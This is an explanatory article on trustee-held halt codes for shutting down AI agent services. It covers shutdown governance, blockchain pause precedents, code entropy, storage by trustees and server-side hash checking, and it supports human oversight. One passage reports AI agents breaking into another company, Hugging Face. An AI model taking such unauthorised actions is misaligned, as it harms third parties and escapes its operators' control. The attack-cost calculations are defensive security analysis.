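# Halt codes held by trustees: emergency shutdown of AI systems without a central login

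## What a trustee-held halt code is

A halt code is a random secret that can only be used to stop a computer system. The organisation running the system (the operator) gives the code to a trustee, a named person or body outside its daily chain of command. The trustee can then stop the system without having an account on it or asking an administrator. "Trustee" here means someone entrusted with something and does not imply a legal trust. The systems discussed are AI systems, especially AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision and often hold credentials for other services.

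"Halt code" is not an established term, and as of October 2026 no AI developer appears to have publicly described a deployed system that works this way. Someone could build one from known parts. Most of these come from outside AI, particularly from blockchain projects, where several teams have had to decide who may pause a system that holds other people's money.

### Who holds the switch now

Normally, the same people who run a hosted service have the power to stop it. An administrator, meaning a person who controls the system through a privileged account, logs in and shuts it down. This usually works, but the administrator may be asleep or on a plane, a fault in the login system may lock out everyone who relies on it, or an intruder may have taken over the account. The administrator may also be able to stop the system but reluctant to, because a shutdown costs the company money and the emergency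 might be a false alarm.

Most of what AI companies have described so far works this way. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), automated alerts at OpenAI page researchers and security engineers, who pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing when in doubt is a sensible default, but the company's own responders still make the decision. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told two members of Congress that its engineers are developing automated shutdown. Such automation would remove people from the decision without involving anyone outside the company.

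Commercial products follow the same pattern. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes "Agent Kill Switch", a product from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* leaves open whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should trigger the switch. Either could easily have something to lose from a stop.

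The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that stopping a system is an institutional practice and that a red button is only part of it. He divides the problem into what can be interrupted, who may stop what, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts. A halt code mainly settles who may stop what, and it gives a trustee no evidence that a stop is justified. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI needed four days to trace the intrusion to its own systems. During those days, an outside trustee with a valid code for those agents would probably have seen no reason to use it.

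A halt code would also be useless for a system that nobody can technically stop. Perez had two language models classify some 1,200 incidents of AI harm, and they found no stop in roughly eighty percent of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, informational and economic harms mostly lacked a legal or institutional element, which a halt code could supply. For agentic systems, the missing element was mostly technical.

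Permission to press a button also doesn't guarantee that somebody will press it. Perez recounts an accident at a Massachusetts transit station in February 2026, in which riders walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes. Any of them could have pressed the marked stop button beside them. Naming trustees might help, since each would know that the job is theirs, but each of five trustees could still assume that one of the other four is dealing with it.

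### The design from start to finish

Take a company that hosts an AI agent service. It has one administrator and five trustees, A, B, C, D and E. Each trustee holds a different halt code, and any one of the five codes stops the whole service. For trustee A the sequence runs like this:

1. The server generates a long random string as A's code.
2. The server displays the string once, and A copies it to a safe place.
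3. The server computes a hash of the string (a kind of fingerprint, explained below), stores the hash next to A's name and discards the string itself.
4. Some months later A learns that the agents are doing damage, and the administrator is not answering. A opens a public halt page and types in the code. The page asks for no username or password.
5. The server hashes what A typed and finds that the result matches a stored hash.
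6. The server records the service as halted, stops the agents and cuts off their access to other services.
7. The server logs the time and which code it accepted, and alerts the administrator and the other trustees.
8. A's code no longer works. After a review the operator issues A a new one, or chooses another trustee.

If A loses the code before any emergency, the operator can revoke it by deleting or disabling its hash on the server, and the code no longer works. The five trustees hold different codes so that B, C, D and E can still use theirs after A's is revoked, and so that the log shows which trustee's code stopped the service.

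In this example, the codes work as described if the administrator is absent or locked out. But an administrator who controls the server completely can delete all five hashes or disconnect the halt page. The codes therefore work against an unwilling administrator, or an intruder using the administrator's account, only if the checking and halting happen somewhere that account cannot reach.

### Bearer credentials and hashes

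A halt code is a bearer credential, which means it works for whoever presents it, as a banknote does. The server checks the code but not the identity of the person using it. The trustee therefore doesn't need the login system, but a thief who has the code can stop the service as easily as the trustee can.

Engineers have accepted this trade-off elsewhere. Optimism runs a family of networks on top of the Ethereum blockchain, with an emergency mechanism that pauses withdrawals. Its *DeputyPauseModule* specification, which still has the status "Proposed", provides for a "deputy" key whose holder can sign an authorisation to pause. Any address on the network may then deliver that authorisation. The contract (a program running on the blockchain) checks the signature and a nonce, a number that makes each authorisation unique, and refuses any nonce it has already accepted. This closely resembles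 a halt code, except that the deputy can use the key without revealing it, whereas a trustee has to hand over the secret itself.

A hash is the output of a one-way function: computing it from the input is quick, and nobody has a practical way of running the computation backwards. Write H for the function and c_A for trustee A's code. The server keeps only

h_A = H(c_A)

and does the same for the other four. When somebody submits a string x, the server computes H(x) and looks for the result among h_A to h_E. An intruder who copies all five hashes still cannot halt the service, provided that the codes have enough entropy, or unpredictability, to make guessing hopeless.

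### How many people must agree

Under k-of-n approval, an action takes effect only when at least k of the n holders agree. In the running example, k = 1 and n = 5, so any one of the five holders can act alone. Lido, a cryptocurrency staking protocol whose token holders govern it by vote, has used a higher threshold for its emergency pause. Lido's *Emergency Brakes* lists a committee of six signers, three of whom had to agree.

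Raising k makes a false halt less likely, meaning a halt triggered by error, theft, coercion or malice when there is no emergency. It also makes a missed halt more likely, meaning an emergency in which nobody gives a valid halt in time. Part of the drawback is delay. When Lido's committee rehearsed an emergency, the signers took slightly under 25 minutes to get online, agree on what to do and send the transaction, according to the drill report in Lido's *Renew GateSeal for the Withdrawal Queue and Validator Exit Bus Oracle*. All the signers were reachable that day. A single trustee can act without gathering the others and reaching agreement, but then no colleague has the chance to spot a false alarm.

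### Latches and timed pauses

A stopped program may start again, because hosting software routinely restarts programs that have crashed and may treat a deliberate stop as a crash. The design therefore needs a latch, which is a stored "halted" state that persists through restarts until someone with authority clears it. Every component checks the latch before it starts work.

Lido's *GateSeal*, by contrast, pauses contracts until a set time, at most 14 days later, and then they resume automatically. The project calls it "a one-time panic button". The time limit is meant to contain the damage if a thief captures the committee's account. At worst, withdrawals stop for two weeks, or less if the token holders vote to resume sooner. That is attractive for a payment system, but an automatic restart seems undesirable for an AI service that somebody halted because it was attacking other companies.

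Lido found that a fixed pause could be too short. It had added a governance procedure that may take longer than the pause, so it needed a separate component, in effect a latch, that could extend the pause until governance explicitly ended it. Lido's *CircuitBreaker*, the successor to GateSeal, starts with a 21-day pause, which allows about ten days for two consecutive votes, four for a mandatory delay and seven for analysis and coordination.

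### Two meanings of "one-time"

People call a secret "one-time" for two unrelated reasons. One-time display means the system shows the secret only when it is created and offers no way to retrieve it later. Single use means the secret stops working once the system accepts it. For example, many web services issue access tokens that a developer sees once and then uses thousands of times. A gift card is the reverse, since the owner can read the number as often as they like but spend it only once.

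A halt code is displayed only once and can be used only once. One-time display means that neither the operator's staff nor an intruder can look the code up afterwards. ZeroClaw's *feat(security): add otp and estop phase-1 foundation* uses one-time display for another purpose in an open-source AI agent, which prints the enrolment link for its one-time passwords only once. After A has typed the halt code into a web page or read it out over the telephone, other people or machines may have a copy, and single use is meant to make that copy worthless.

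Because each code works only once, A cannot repeat the halt. If the administrator restarts the service an hour later with the fault still in it, the next halt has to come from B, C, D or E. Lido accepts the same limit in CircuitBreaker, where a committee that pauses a contract cannot pause it again until a full vote restores its right to do so.

### A power to stop and nothing more

A trustee with a halt code cannot read customers' data, instruct the agents, change their settings or restart the service. Restart authority, the power to clear a halt, can belong to entirely different people from those who can cause one. Under Optimism's *Stage 1 Roles and Requirements*, for example, the Pause Deputy can trigger the pause but cannot lift it or reset the mechanism.

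An operator would probably not give secrets to outsiders on any other terms. Optimism's severity ratings are consistent with this. The module's specification rates a flaw that lets a stranger trigger the pause as "high", and one that lets the deputy do anything besides pausing as "critical".

The revocation certificate in OpenPGP, a standard for encrypting and signing messages, is an older device similar to the stop-only secret. A user can prepare the certificate in advance, which declares their own key invalid, and leave it with a friend. The friend cannot use it to read the user's mail or sign anything in the user's name, but can publish it to disable the key. Gillmor and Gallagher (2025), in *Revocation in OpenPGP*, point out that a trusted holder can do this at any time, and advise the parties to agree beforehand on what should prompt it. The same advice applies to halt codes, although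 an OpenPGP revocation is permanent and a halted service can be restored.

### Shareable execution control

The closest early statement of the idea in AI research seems to be a few pages of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a long research agenda by Critch and Krueger (2020). They asked who should be able to shut down a powerful AI system that serves several stakeholders. They suggested that shutting down some systems should perhaps require full consensus, while for others every stakeholder might have unilateral authority. They also proposed research on "shareable execution control", which would give each stakeholder control over some aspect of a system's execution.

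In the motivating example, the Alpha Institute worries about the risks that a rival, the Beta Institute, might take with a new AI technology. Alpha therefore gives Beta some direct control over Alpha's use of the technology and gets similar control over Beta's use in return. An everyday analogy is a hiring committee, which usually turns down a candidate if one member objects strongly enough.

Critch and Krueger's simplest technical example is a system that will not run until several users have entered passwords. This reverses a halt code, since the holders act to let the system run rather than to stop it. If k of n holders must consent, n − k + 1 refusals block the system. When all five of five holders must consent, one refusal is enough, just as one halt code is in the running example. In that case a lost start password keeps the system off, whereas a lost halt code leaves it running with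 one fewer person able to stop it. Start passwords are therefore safer against missed halts but much more annoying to use, and they do nothing about an agent that goes wrong after it has started unless the system keeps asking for them.

Critch and Krueger worried that stakeholders might shut down their parts of the system so often that it became useless, for instance if they disagreed about whether it was working correctly. The graver danger is abuse. Once a society depends on an AI system, anyone who can shut it down can threaten to do so, and a malicious actor who gained that access could use it for extortion. They concluded that only highly secure and trustworthy institutions should have such access, if anyone does, and that it should probably be revocable when someone suspects abuse. They also saw the same worry as an argument against building AI systems whose sudden shutdown would cause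 widespread harm, a point that designers of kill switches tend to overlook.

This affects the choice of trustees more than the cryptography. Five private individuals with codes on slips of paper would not obviously meet the standard of a "highly secure" institution. That may not matter much for a modest agent service, where a false halt wastes some hours of work, but it would matter a great deal for a system that hospitals or power grids rely on.

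### What exists and what is missing

The closest working arrangement is again Optimism's. The Optimism Foundation authorised two companies, the developer OP Labs and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, to keep "pre-signed" pauses. These were complete emergency transactions that authorised staff at either company could send unilaterally, which is very close to a halt code held by an outside body. At OP Labs, however, sending the pause still required a login. According to its staff instructions, OP Labs stored the pre-signed pause in a cloud provider's secret store, and the engineer on call had to authenticate to the company's systems and connect through its private network before sending it. An outage or a lockout there would have disabled the emergency stop as well.

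OP Labs' *Proposal Preview* proposed replacing the pre-signed transactions with the deputy key, partly because some upgrades forced the foundation to re-sign them all. The foundation would rotate the key about every three months and could share it with chosen outside organisations.

AI researchers have proposed similar mechanisms, but with holders other than trustees in mind. Forzani (2026), in a Princeton thesis, presents a hardware kill switch for AI chips that responds to a 64-byte authenticated message from a trusted external monitor and uses a counter to reject repeated messages. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through a chip, but acknowledges that new hardware takes years to design and longer to replace existing hardware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives the capacity for emergency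 shutdown to the authorities. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives the power to stop an agent to the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. When the principal revokes the agent's authority, every credential derived from that authority also becomes invalid, including those of the agent's sub-agents.

The blockchain precedents are better evidence for how to authorise a halt than for how to carry it out. They show that engineers can build an authorisation that only stops things, works once and does not wait for a vote. But pausing a contract means changing a value on a shared ledger, after which the network rejects the forbidden transactions. An AI agent service has processes running on many machines, credentials already issued to other companies' systems, and perhaps sub-agents running elsewhere, and a valid code does not stop any of these by itself.

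## Creating a code and showing it once

Before trustee A can present a valid code, the operator has to create one and give A an accurate copy. The server generates random bits and converts them into characters that a person can read and type, and A confirms that the copy is correct. Nobody appears to have studied how people handle halt codes, but many websites issue a similar code, called a recovery code, which lets users back into an account after they lose a password or a phone. Researchers have studied how websites issue recovery codes and how people store and lose them.

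### Random bits and guessing

The bits should come from a cryptographic random generator, a program whose output nobody can predict even after seeing what it produced earlier. Every major operating system includes one. An ordinary generator can produce codes that look just as random but are much easier to guess. If a programmer starts an ordinary generator from the time of issue in whole seconds, an attacker who knows the year of issue has only about 31.5 million candidates to try. The code may be 26 characters long, but it has only about 25 bits of entropy. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) is the current login standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* requires an approved generator with a strength of at least 112 bits.

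An attacker who has no copy of a code can still type guesses into the public halt page. If a code has b bits of entropy, one guess matches it with probability 1/2^b. The page asks for no username and accepts any of the N live codes, so each guess tests all of them at once and succeeds with probability N/2^b. At r guesses a second for t seconds, the chance of at least one success is

P ≈ N·r·t / 2^b

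as long as the answer is small. In the running example N is 5. If the server lets through 100 guesses a second for a year (about 31.5 million seconds), the attacker gets roughly 1.6 × 10^10 chances of a match. Dividing by 2^40, which is about 1.1 × 10^12, gives 1.4%.

| Entropy | Chance of a successful guess in a year | Characters in Base32 | Decimal digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.4% | 8 | 13 |
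| 64 bits | about 1 in 1.2 billion | 13 | 20 |
| 112 bits | about 3 × 10^-24 | 23 | 34 |
| 128 bits | about 5 × 10^-29 | 26 | 39 |

A risk of 1.4% might be tolerable for one small service, but it grows with the number of codes. A hosting company that ran a single halt page for 10,000 customers, each with five trustees, would have 50,000 live codes. At 40 bits, the same attacker would halt some customer every two or three days.

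The operator can slow down guessing at the halt page, but it has to rely mainly on the codes' entropy to prevent a correct guess. Websites often use much shorter codes because they count wrong guesses, and NIST requires a service to disable a credential after at most 100 consecutive failures. A wrong guess at the halt page isn't aimed at any one trustee's code, so the server has no single code to disable. If it disabled all five codes or closed the page, anyone could disable the emergency stop by entering 100 wrong codes.

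A sensible minimum for a halt code is 112 bits. NIST sets this minimum for "binding codes", which attach a new device to an account, when the code is entered without an identifier. With an identifier, they need only 40 bits. NIST's 64-bit minimum for recovery codes is a weaker comparison because those codes belong to a known account, while a halt code stands alone. A halt code also has to stay secure for months or years, whereas a binding code expires after ten minutes. Using 128 bits adds only three characters. Codes this long also defeat offline guessing by someone who has stolen the hashes.

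### Characters people can copy

Twenty-six characters are a lot to copy by hand, so the choice of alphabet matters. *Base32 for Humans* (Crockford and Davis, 2026) specifies an alphabet of ten digits and 22 letters, in which each character carries five bits. The document is only a draft standard, but Crockford published the alphabet in the early 2000s and programmers have used it widely since. The alphabet leaves out I and L, which resemble 1, O, which resembles 0, and U, which resembles V and can produce obscenities by accident. If A types I, L or O, the software converts the letter to the digit it resembles. The software also accepts lower case, and it ignores hyphens, so the operator can break the code into short groups.

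Other encodings suit this purpose less well. Decimal digits are familiar but make the code one and a half times as long. Base64 needs only 22 characters for 128 bits, but its mix of upper case, lower case and symbols would be very hard to read out over the telephone. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) sets out the older Base32 encoding, which also has five bits per character but keeps some of the confusing letters and can end in padding that A would have to copy for no benefit.

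Crockford and Davis also allow a check symbol at the end. The server treats the code as one large number, divides it by 37 and encodes the remainder. Since 37 is a prime number greater than 32, changing any one character or swapping two unequal neighbours always produces a mismatch. A complete 128-bit code might look like this, with the final T as the check symbol:

7K2M-Q9XD-4THW-0R6B-N8YJ-3FV5-PCT

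There are 37 possible remainders but only 32 characters in the alphabet, so the scheme needs five extra check symbols, including a tilde and a dollar sign. An operator who doesn't want trustees to have to read these symbols out over the telephone can draw a new code whenever one comes up. This reduces the code's entropy by about a fifth of a bit.

The check symbol lets the halt page report a typing error rather than only reject the code. A then knows to look at the paper again instead of concluding that someone has revoked the code. The symbol adds no security, because an attacker can calculate it too.

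Höltervennhoff, Wöhler and colleagues (2024), in *A Mixed-Methods Study on User Experiences and Challenges of Recovery Codes*, surveyed 281 users of Tuta, an encrypted email provider, and analysed 196 threads about account recovery from its Reddit support forum. Tuta's recovery code is 64 characters long, in groups of four. In 31 threads, users had a code but could not get it to work. The researchers suspect copying mistakes in many of these cases. One user eventually noticed that they had confused "1" and "I", and two thought the spaces between the groups were to blame. A halt code is less than half as long and avoids the confusion between "1" and "I", but its alphabet still contains 5 and S, and 2 and Z, which look alike in handwriting, so printing the code is safer than writing it out.

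### Display and confirmation

NIST requires secure delivery for secrets of this kind, for example in a meeting, through an authenticated online session or by post. A has no account with the operator, so a meeting or a letter is the natural choice. A meeting is better because A can check the copy while the code is still on the screen.

A should then type the code back in from the finished copy, and the server should compare hashes without halting anything. Pasting the code from the clipboard would not show that the paper copy is correct. Few websites take this step. For *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023), Amft, Krause and colleagues read the help pages of 1,303 websites that offer multi-factor authentication (a login that needs something besides a password) and found that 35% of the sites described backup codes as a way to recover an account. The researchers then opened accounts at 71 sites.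 Of the 39 that issued backup codes, only six tried to check that the user had saved them.

After the confirmation, the server discards the code, so neither staff nor intruders can look it up later. Tuta, by contrast, lets users view their recovery code again from inside the account. This helps someone who has lost the paper copy, although only 145 of the 229 survey participants who knew about the code also knew how to view or replace it. It may also help an intruder. When the code is shown only once, a trustee who loses it has to ask for a new one.

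Showing a code only once does not prevent people or software from copying it while it is displayed. Malware can capture the screen, and so can a browser extension with permission to read pages. A web server may log complete responses, including the code. A backup may run just before the server deletes the plaintext, and a printer may keep the job in its memory. Emailing the code leaves copies in at least two mailboxes. A photograph of the screen may end up in a cloud album, since many phones upload pictures automatically. The operator should therefore keep the code out of databases and logs altogether, and preferably display it on a machine used for nothing else.

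A also has to trust that the operator discarded the code. This matters less than it would for a password, because the operator can stop its own service without A's code. The main danger is a false record of who halted the service. If a copy of the code survives in a log, an employee could use it in A's name, and A would struggle to prove it was someone else.

### Codes that the trustee generates

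A can avoid this problem by creating the code on A's own device and sending the operator only the hash, h_A. The operator then doesn't see the code until A uses it. The hash doesn't need to be kept secret in transit, provided that the code has 128 bits of entropy, but the operator does need to know that it came from A. If an attacker substituted the hash of their own code, the attacker's code would work and A's would not. Comparing the whole hash by telephone is tedious, but it would expose the substitution.

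The drawback is that the operator can't judge the quality of the code. The hash of a birthday looks just as random as the hash of 128 random bits, so a trustee who picks something memorable exposes the service to guessing without anyone noticing. Some people would do this if they could. In the Reddit threads that Höltervennhoff and colleagues collected, one user was trying to make up a recovery code and asked what rules it had to follow, and another objected that users had no control over the code's length or content. NIST encourages services to accept authenticators that users already own, but expects the service to find out what those authenticators can do. Some hardware devices can supply a signed statement of their make and capabilities for this purpose, but a hash of unknown text provides no such information.

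Tuta's software generates the recovery code on the user's own device, which is a reasonable compromise. A halt-code operator could likewise publish a small program for A to run on a computer without a network connection. A would have to trust the program, but outsiders could inspect it more easily than the operator's servers, logs and backups. To test the paper copy without revealing the code to anyone, A could run the program again each year, type in the code and compare the resulting hash with the one the operator reports having stored.

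For most services, a code that the operator generates and hands over at a meeting is probably good enough. Having the trustee generate the code seems worth the trouble when the trustee is supposed to be independent of the operator, as a regulator or auditor would be, and a dispute about who halted the system could be expensive.

### How people keep recovery codes

Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked the 229 Tuta users who knew about their recovery code where they kept it. About 34% had put it in a password manager, 14% had written it down, 11% had printed it and 13% had saved it as a file or picture. Smaller groups used another device or online storage, and some said only that they kept it in a "safe place". Only 15% mentioned a second copy or more than one method. Seven people had not saved the code or could not remember what they had done with it.

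The researchers also asked how long it would take to reach the code. About 45% said they could reach it immediately, another 28% said within ten minutes, and 8% said they would need up to a day or longer. Password manager users were the most likely to expect access within ten minutes, at 91%, compared with 64% of people with printed codes and 56% of those with handwritten ones.

These times look encouraging for a design with several trustees. If each of five trustees had an independent 73% chance of finding the code within ten minutes, all five would fail only about once in 700 emergencies. But real trustees won't be independent. They may all be asleep in the same time zone, or rely on the same password manager during an outage. The Tuta figures are also people's own estimates for an ordinary day. An operator that wants a quick halt at 3 a.m. should choose trustees in different time zones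 and rehearse with them.

The evidence on loss is harder to use because both samples are biased. In 48 of the Reddit threads, users had lost their recovery code, and in 37 of those they had also lost their password. When they gave a reason, it was usually something like a factory reset or a broken hard drive, and two had trouble with the password manager that held the code. But people post in a support forum because something has gone wrong, so the threads can't show how often users lose their codes. The survey has the opposite bias because it went out with Tuta's newsletter, which most people who had lost their accounts would not have received. Only 29 of the 281 participants had ever tried to recover an account. Of those, 20 succeeded and seven lost the account.

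Trustees should do better than these users in some respects, because the operator chooses a handful of people, can explain the job to them in person and can check on them every year. But a Tuta user is protecting their own mail, while a trustee is looking after a code for someone else's system and may not think about it for years. Tuta's users are also probably more security-conscious than most people. Höltervennhoff and colleagues expect a more typical group to use password managers less, and think more of them might not save the code at all. The studies are therefore useful for learning how codes go missing or fail, but not for estimating how often this would happen to trustees.

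There is a little evidence that people can recover a login with help from others. In a small 2009 laboratory study described by Amft and colleagues, 17 of 19 participants regained access through people they had named in advance, although some forgot whom they had named. An operator would keep a list of its trustees, so the more likely problem is that a trustee forgets having the code. NIST recommends reminding account holders every year to review their list of people who have agreed to receive recovery codes for them. The messaging app Signal periodically asks users to re-enter their PIN, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study in which 76% of participants had left those reminders on. It seems reasonable to ask trustees to do a yearly test.

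### Where a trustee should keep the code

Paper works even if all of A's devices are broken, and a remote intruder can't copy it. NIST likewise intends people to keep saved recovery codes offline. But a visitor can photograph the paper and leave no trace. A tamper-evident envelope helps, because an intact seal suggests that nobody has read the code. A can't test the copy without breaking the seal, so the best time to test it is just before sealing. An office safe protects the envelope well, but if A lives an hour away, A would probably take too long to reach it in an emergency at night.

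A password manager is quicker and is available on A's phone. Because A has no password for the system, A avoids the problem Höltervennhoff and colleagues raise, that an ordinary user who keeps a password and its recovery code in the same place can lose both together. A should avoid a manager that depends on the operator's login system, which the emergency may have disabled. One printed copy at home and one entry in a password manager would cover most accidents, but would give a thief two places to look.

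A hardware token can hold a secret key and sign a halt order without releasing the key, much as the holder of Optimism's deputy key signs a pause. This also protects against phishing, in which an attacker lures A to a fake website. NIST doesn't count any code that a person types as resistant to phishing, because the fake site can pass the code on to the real one. A fake halt page could collect A's code for later use or, worse, convince A in a real emergency that the service had stopped while the agents kept running.

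Tokens are also a problem at 3 a.m., because A has to find the token, a compatible computer and possibly a PIN. NIST requires the token to stop working after ten consecutive wrong PINs. Of the 1,303 websites that Amft and colleagues examined, 179 accepted hardware tokens for logging in, but none offered them for recovery. The researchers suspect the sites worried that tokens would be hard to use and that people would lose access to them.

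Printing the address of the halt page on the same sheet as a paper code is an easy defence against phishing. Seven of the Tuta users instead disguised the code, for instance by storing it without any context so that a stranger wouldn't recognise it. That would also confuse a spouse or colleague searching A's desk on A's instructions during an emergency.

Secure storage can't protect against everything A might do with the code. In its guidance on designing systems for recovery, Google points out that a person with access may have a lapse of judgement, want to cause harm, fall for a trick or act under coercion. If A loses the code, NIST's general rule is to assume that someone has stolen it, so A should report the loss at once. The operator must then verify that the person asking for a replacement is A. When Amft and colleagues pretended to have lost their phones, they got back into 37 of their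 71 accounts, and in 26 of those, access to the email inbox was enough. If an operator sends a new halt code to anyone who can write from A's email address, the code is no more secure than A's inbox.

If A dies, the operator may not hear about it for some time, and meanwhile an heir may have a working halt code. NIST requires services to invalidate a user's credentials promptly after a death, but a service has to learn of the death first. The operator could entrust the code to whoever holds a certain role, such as the partner on call at a law firm, instead of to a named individual. Someone would then always be responsible for the code, but more people would see it. With individual trustees, a yearly phone call to each of the five would reveal a death, a house move or a missing envelope.

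## Storing only a hash and checking a code

While A looks after the paper, the operator's server has to be able to recognise A's code without keeping a copy of it. For each code it keeps a short record. A's record might look like this:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Code identifier | HC-0017 | Names the record in logs and letters |
| Hash | 64 hexadecimal digits | Lets the server recognise the code |
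| Hash method | SHA-256, no salt | Lets later software repeat the calculation |
| Holder | Trustee A | Shows whom to call |
| Status | Active | Changes to "used" or "revoked" |
| Dates | Issued 3 March, tested 3 March | Show when the next yearly test is due |

SHA-256 is a widely used, fast hash function. Short codes need a salt, which is a random value that the server mixes into the hash, but long codes don't. The identifier should be an arbitrary number, because using the first four characters of the code would reveal 20 of its 128 bits.

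Even careful teams sometimes store secrets in plain text. According to the Rust Security Response WG's *crates.io security advisory* (2020), the package registry for the Rust programming language stored its users' access tokens this way. The team found this while investigating a report that the tokens came from a predictable random generator. It had no evidence that anyone had exploited either flaw, but it started hashing the tokens and revoked all existing ones. A Rust developer could get a new token from a web page in a minute, but an operator that revoked five halt codes would need to arrange five meetings or letters to replace them, and nobody could use the emergency stop until the first trustee had a new code.

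### The checking algorithm

When somebody submits a code, the server runs a procedure like this one:

```
submit(text):
    code = parse(text)        // upper case, no hyphens, O becomes 0
    if the check symbol is wrong:
        return "Typing error: please compare with your copy"

    records = look up all records for this service
    h = SHA-256(code)
    match = none
    for each r in records:
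        if equal_in_constant_time(h, r.hash):
            match = r
    if match = none:
        return "Code not accepted"

    in one transaction:
        change match.status to "used" only if it is "active"
        if nothing changed:
            return "Code no longer valid", match.status, match.date
        set the latch to "halted"
        log match.identifier and the time

    stop the agents, retrying until they have stopped
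    return "Halt accepted"
```

The server should never log the text of a failed attempt, because it is often the real code with one wrong character. Anyone who read such an attempt in the log could find the code by trying at most 26 × 31 = 806 variations.

If the code matches but is no longer active, the page tells A when its status changed. NIST allows services to give a similar warning when somebody submits a one-time password twice, because an attacker may have used it first. If the page shows that a trustee's code stopped the service and the trustee did not use it, the trustee can report that someone else did.

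A constant-time comparison takes equally long whether the first character differs or only the last. An ordinary comparison stops at the first difference. If a server stored the codes themselves and compared them that way, an attacker with a precise clock could try all 32 possible first characters, see which took slightly longer to fail, and move on to the second. This would take at most 26 × 32 = 832 guesses, plus repeats to average out network delays. A web-security checklist republished by G5 Cybersecurity therefore rules out comparisons that "short-circuit".

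An attacker who times the comparison can't work out the code one character at a time, because the system compares hashes, and changing one character of a guess changes the whole hash. At worst the timing reveals the stored hash, which is useless to the attacker if the code has 128 bits of entropy. Most programming languages still include a constant-time comparison, so the operator may as well use it.

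### Two requests at once

Suppose A isn't sure the first click worked and clicks again, so two copies of the request reach the server within milliseconds of each other. If the program reads the code's status and updates it in separate steps, it can read "active" for both requests before writing "used" for either, and so accept a single-use code twice.

Developers of widely used software have made this mistake with recovery codes. In Filament, a toolkit for building web applications, one recovery code could open more than one session, according to *CVE-2026-48505 Detail* in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-48505* explains that two requests could read the stored list of codes before either wrote its change back. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33624* (2026) describes the same flaw in Parse Server, a program that handles logins and data for apps, and GitLab's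 *CVE-2026-34224* (2026), published five days later, describes it in a second login route. A halt service that accepts codes through a web page, an app and a telephone desk should send all of them through the same checking procedure, so that developers only have to get this right in one place.

A database transaction is supposed to make a group of changes behave as a single step, but databases often run transactions under weaker guarantees, as The Morning Paper's *ACIDRain* (2017) points out. Wrapping the read and the write in a transaction may therefore not be enough. The pseudocode instead uses one conditional instruction, which changes the status to "used" only if it is still "active". The database applies such changes to a record one at a time, so the second request changes nothing and the program can tell that it came too late. In a similar fix by Parse Server's developers, described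 in Corgea's *Parse Server*, an update fails if another request has already altered the list of codes.

Accepting a halt code twice usually does less harm than accepting a recovery code twice. An attacker who reuses a recovery code gains an extra session, whereas halting a service that is already halted has no effect. However, if a duplicate halt request sits in a queue until the administrator has restarted the service, it will stop the service again without anyone having decided to.

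Another trustee may submit a different code moments after A. The simplest rule is to use up that code too, since somebody may now have a copy of it. Five worried trustees could then use up all five codes in one night, and nobody could halt the service again. Displaying "This service is already halted" above the entry box would prevent most of these extra submissions.

### When the code is used but the service keeps running

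If the server marks A's code as used and then crashes before it halts anything, the agents keep running and A has no code left. Halting first and marking the code afterwards is safer, because a crash between the two steps only leaves A with a code that can be used a second time.

The pseudocode changes the code's status and sets the latch in the same transaction, so a crash leaves either both changes in place or neither. If neither went through, A's code still works and A can try again. If both did, the agents may still be running, but the stored latch records that they have to stop, so the server can finish stopping them when it recovers. This requires the latch and the code records to be in the same database. If they are in different ones, the server should set the latch first.

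The database may also be unreachable, perhaps because of the same emergency. Since the hashes of long codes are useless to a thief, the operator can keep copies of them on several halt servers in different places. Any of these servers could then check A's code and start a halt by itself. Two servers that had lost contact might both accept the same code, so the operator can no longer guarantee that each code works only once. For most services this seems acceptable, because a missed halt could do far more harm than an occasional repeated one.

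### Guessing from a stolen table

An intruder who copies the table of records can guess codes without visiting the halt page. The intruder's own computer hashes one candidate after another and looks for a result that matches a stored hash. This is called offline guessing, and no limit on the halt page can slow it down. A computer that calculates R hashes a second tries every b-bit code in

t = 2^b / R seconds

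and on average finds a given code in half that time. At 10^10 hashes a second, all 40-bit codes take about 110 seconds.

Current hardware can easily reach that speed. In tests reported in Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers*, an RTX 5090 gaming graphics card calculated 27.7 billion SHA-256 hashes a second, while two much more expensive AI chips calculated 15.1 and 24.7 billion. One RTX 5090 could try all the 40-bit codes in 40 seconds.

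Slow hash functions such as bcrypt make each guess take more computation. The operator sets a cost factor, and each increase of one doubles the work. maxdha (2025) reported about 9,900 guesses a second per card at cost 10 in *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds*, on the forum for the password-guessing software Hashcat. This is one user's report, but it agrees with the tests in Tom's Hardware, where the card made about 305,000 guesses a second at cost 5, which takes a thirty-second of the work.

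| Entropy | Fast hash, 10^10 guesses a second | Slow hash, 9,900 guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 0.0001 seconds | 106 seconds |
| 40 bits | 110 seconds | 3.5 years |
| 64 bits | 58 years | 59 million years |
| 112 bits | 1.6 × 10^16 years | 1.7 × 10^22 years |
| 128 bits | 1.1 × 10^21 years | 1.1 × 10^27 years |

A fast hash is enough for a 128-bit code. A billion machines, each making 10^10 guesses a second, would need about a trillion years to try every code. A fast hash isn't enough to protect a 64-bit code against a determined attacker, since a thousand gaming cards could try every code in about eight days. A slow hash makes a 40-bit code much safer, but a thousand cards would still try every code in little more than a day.

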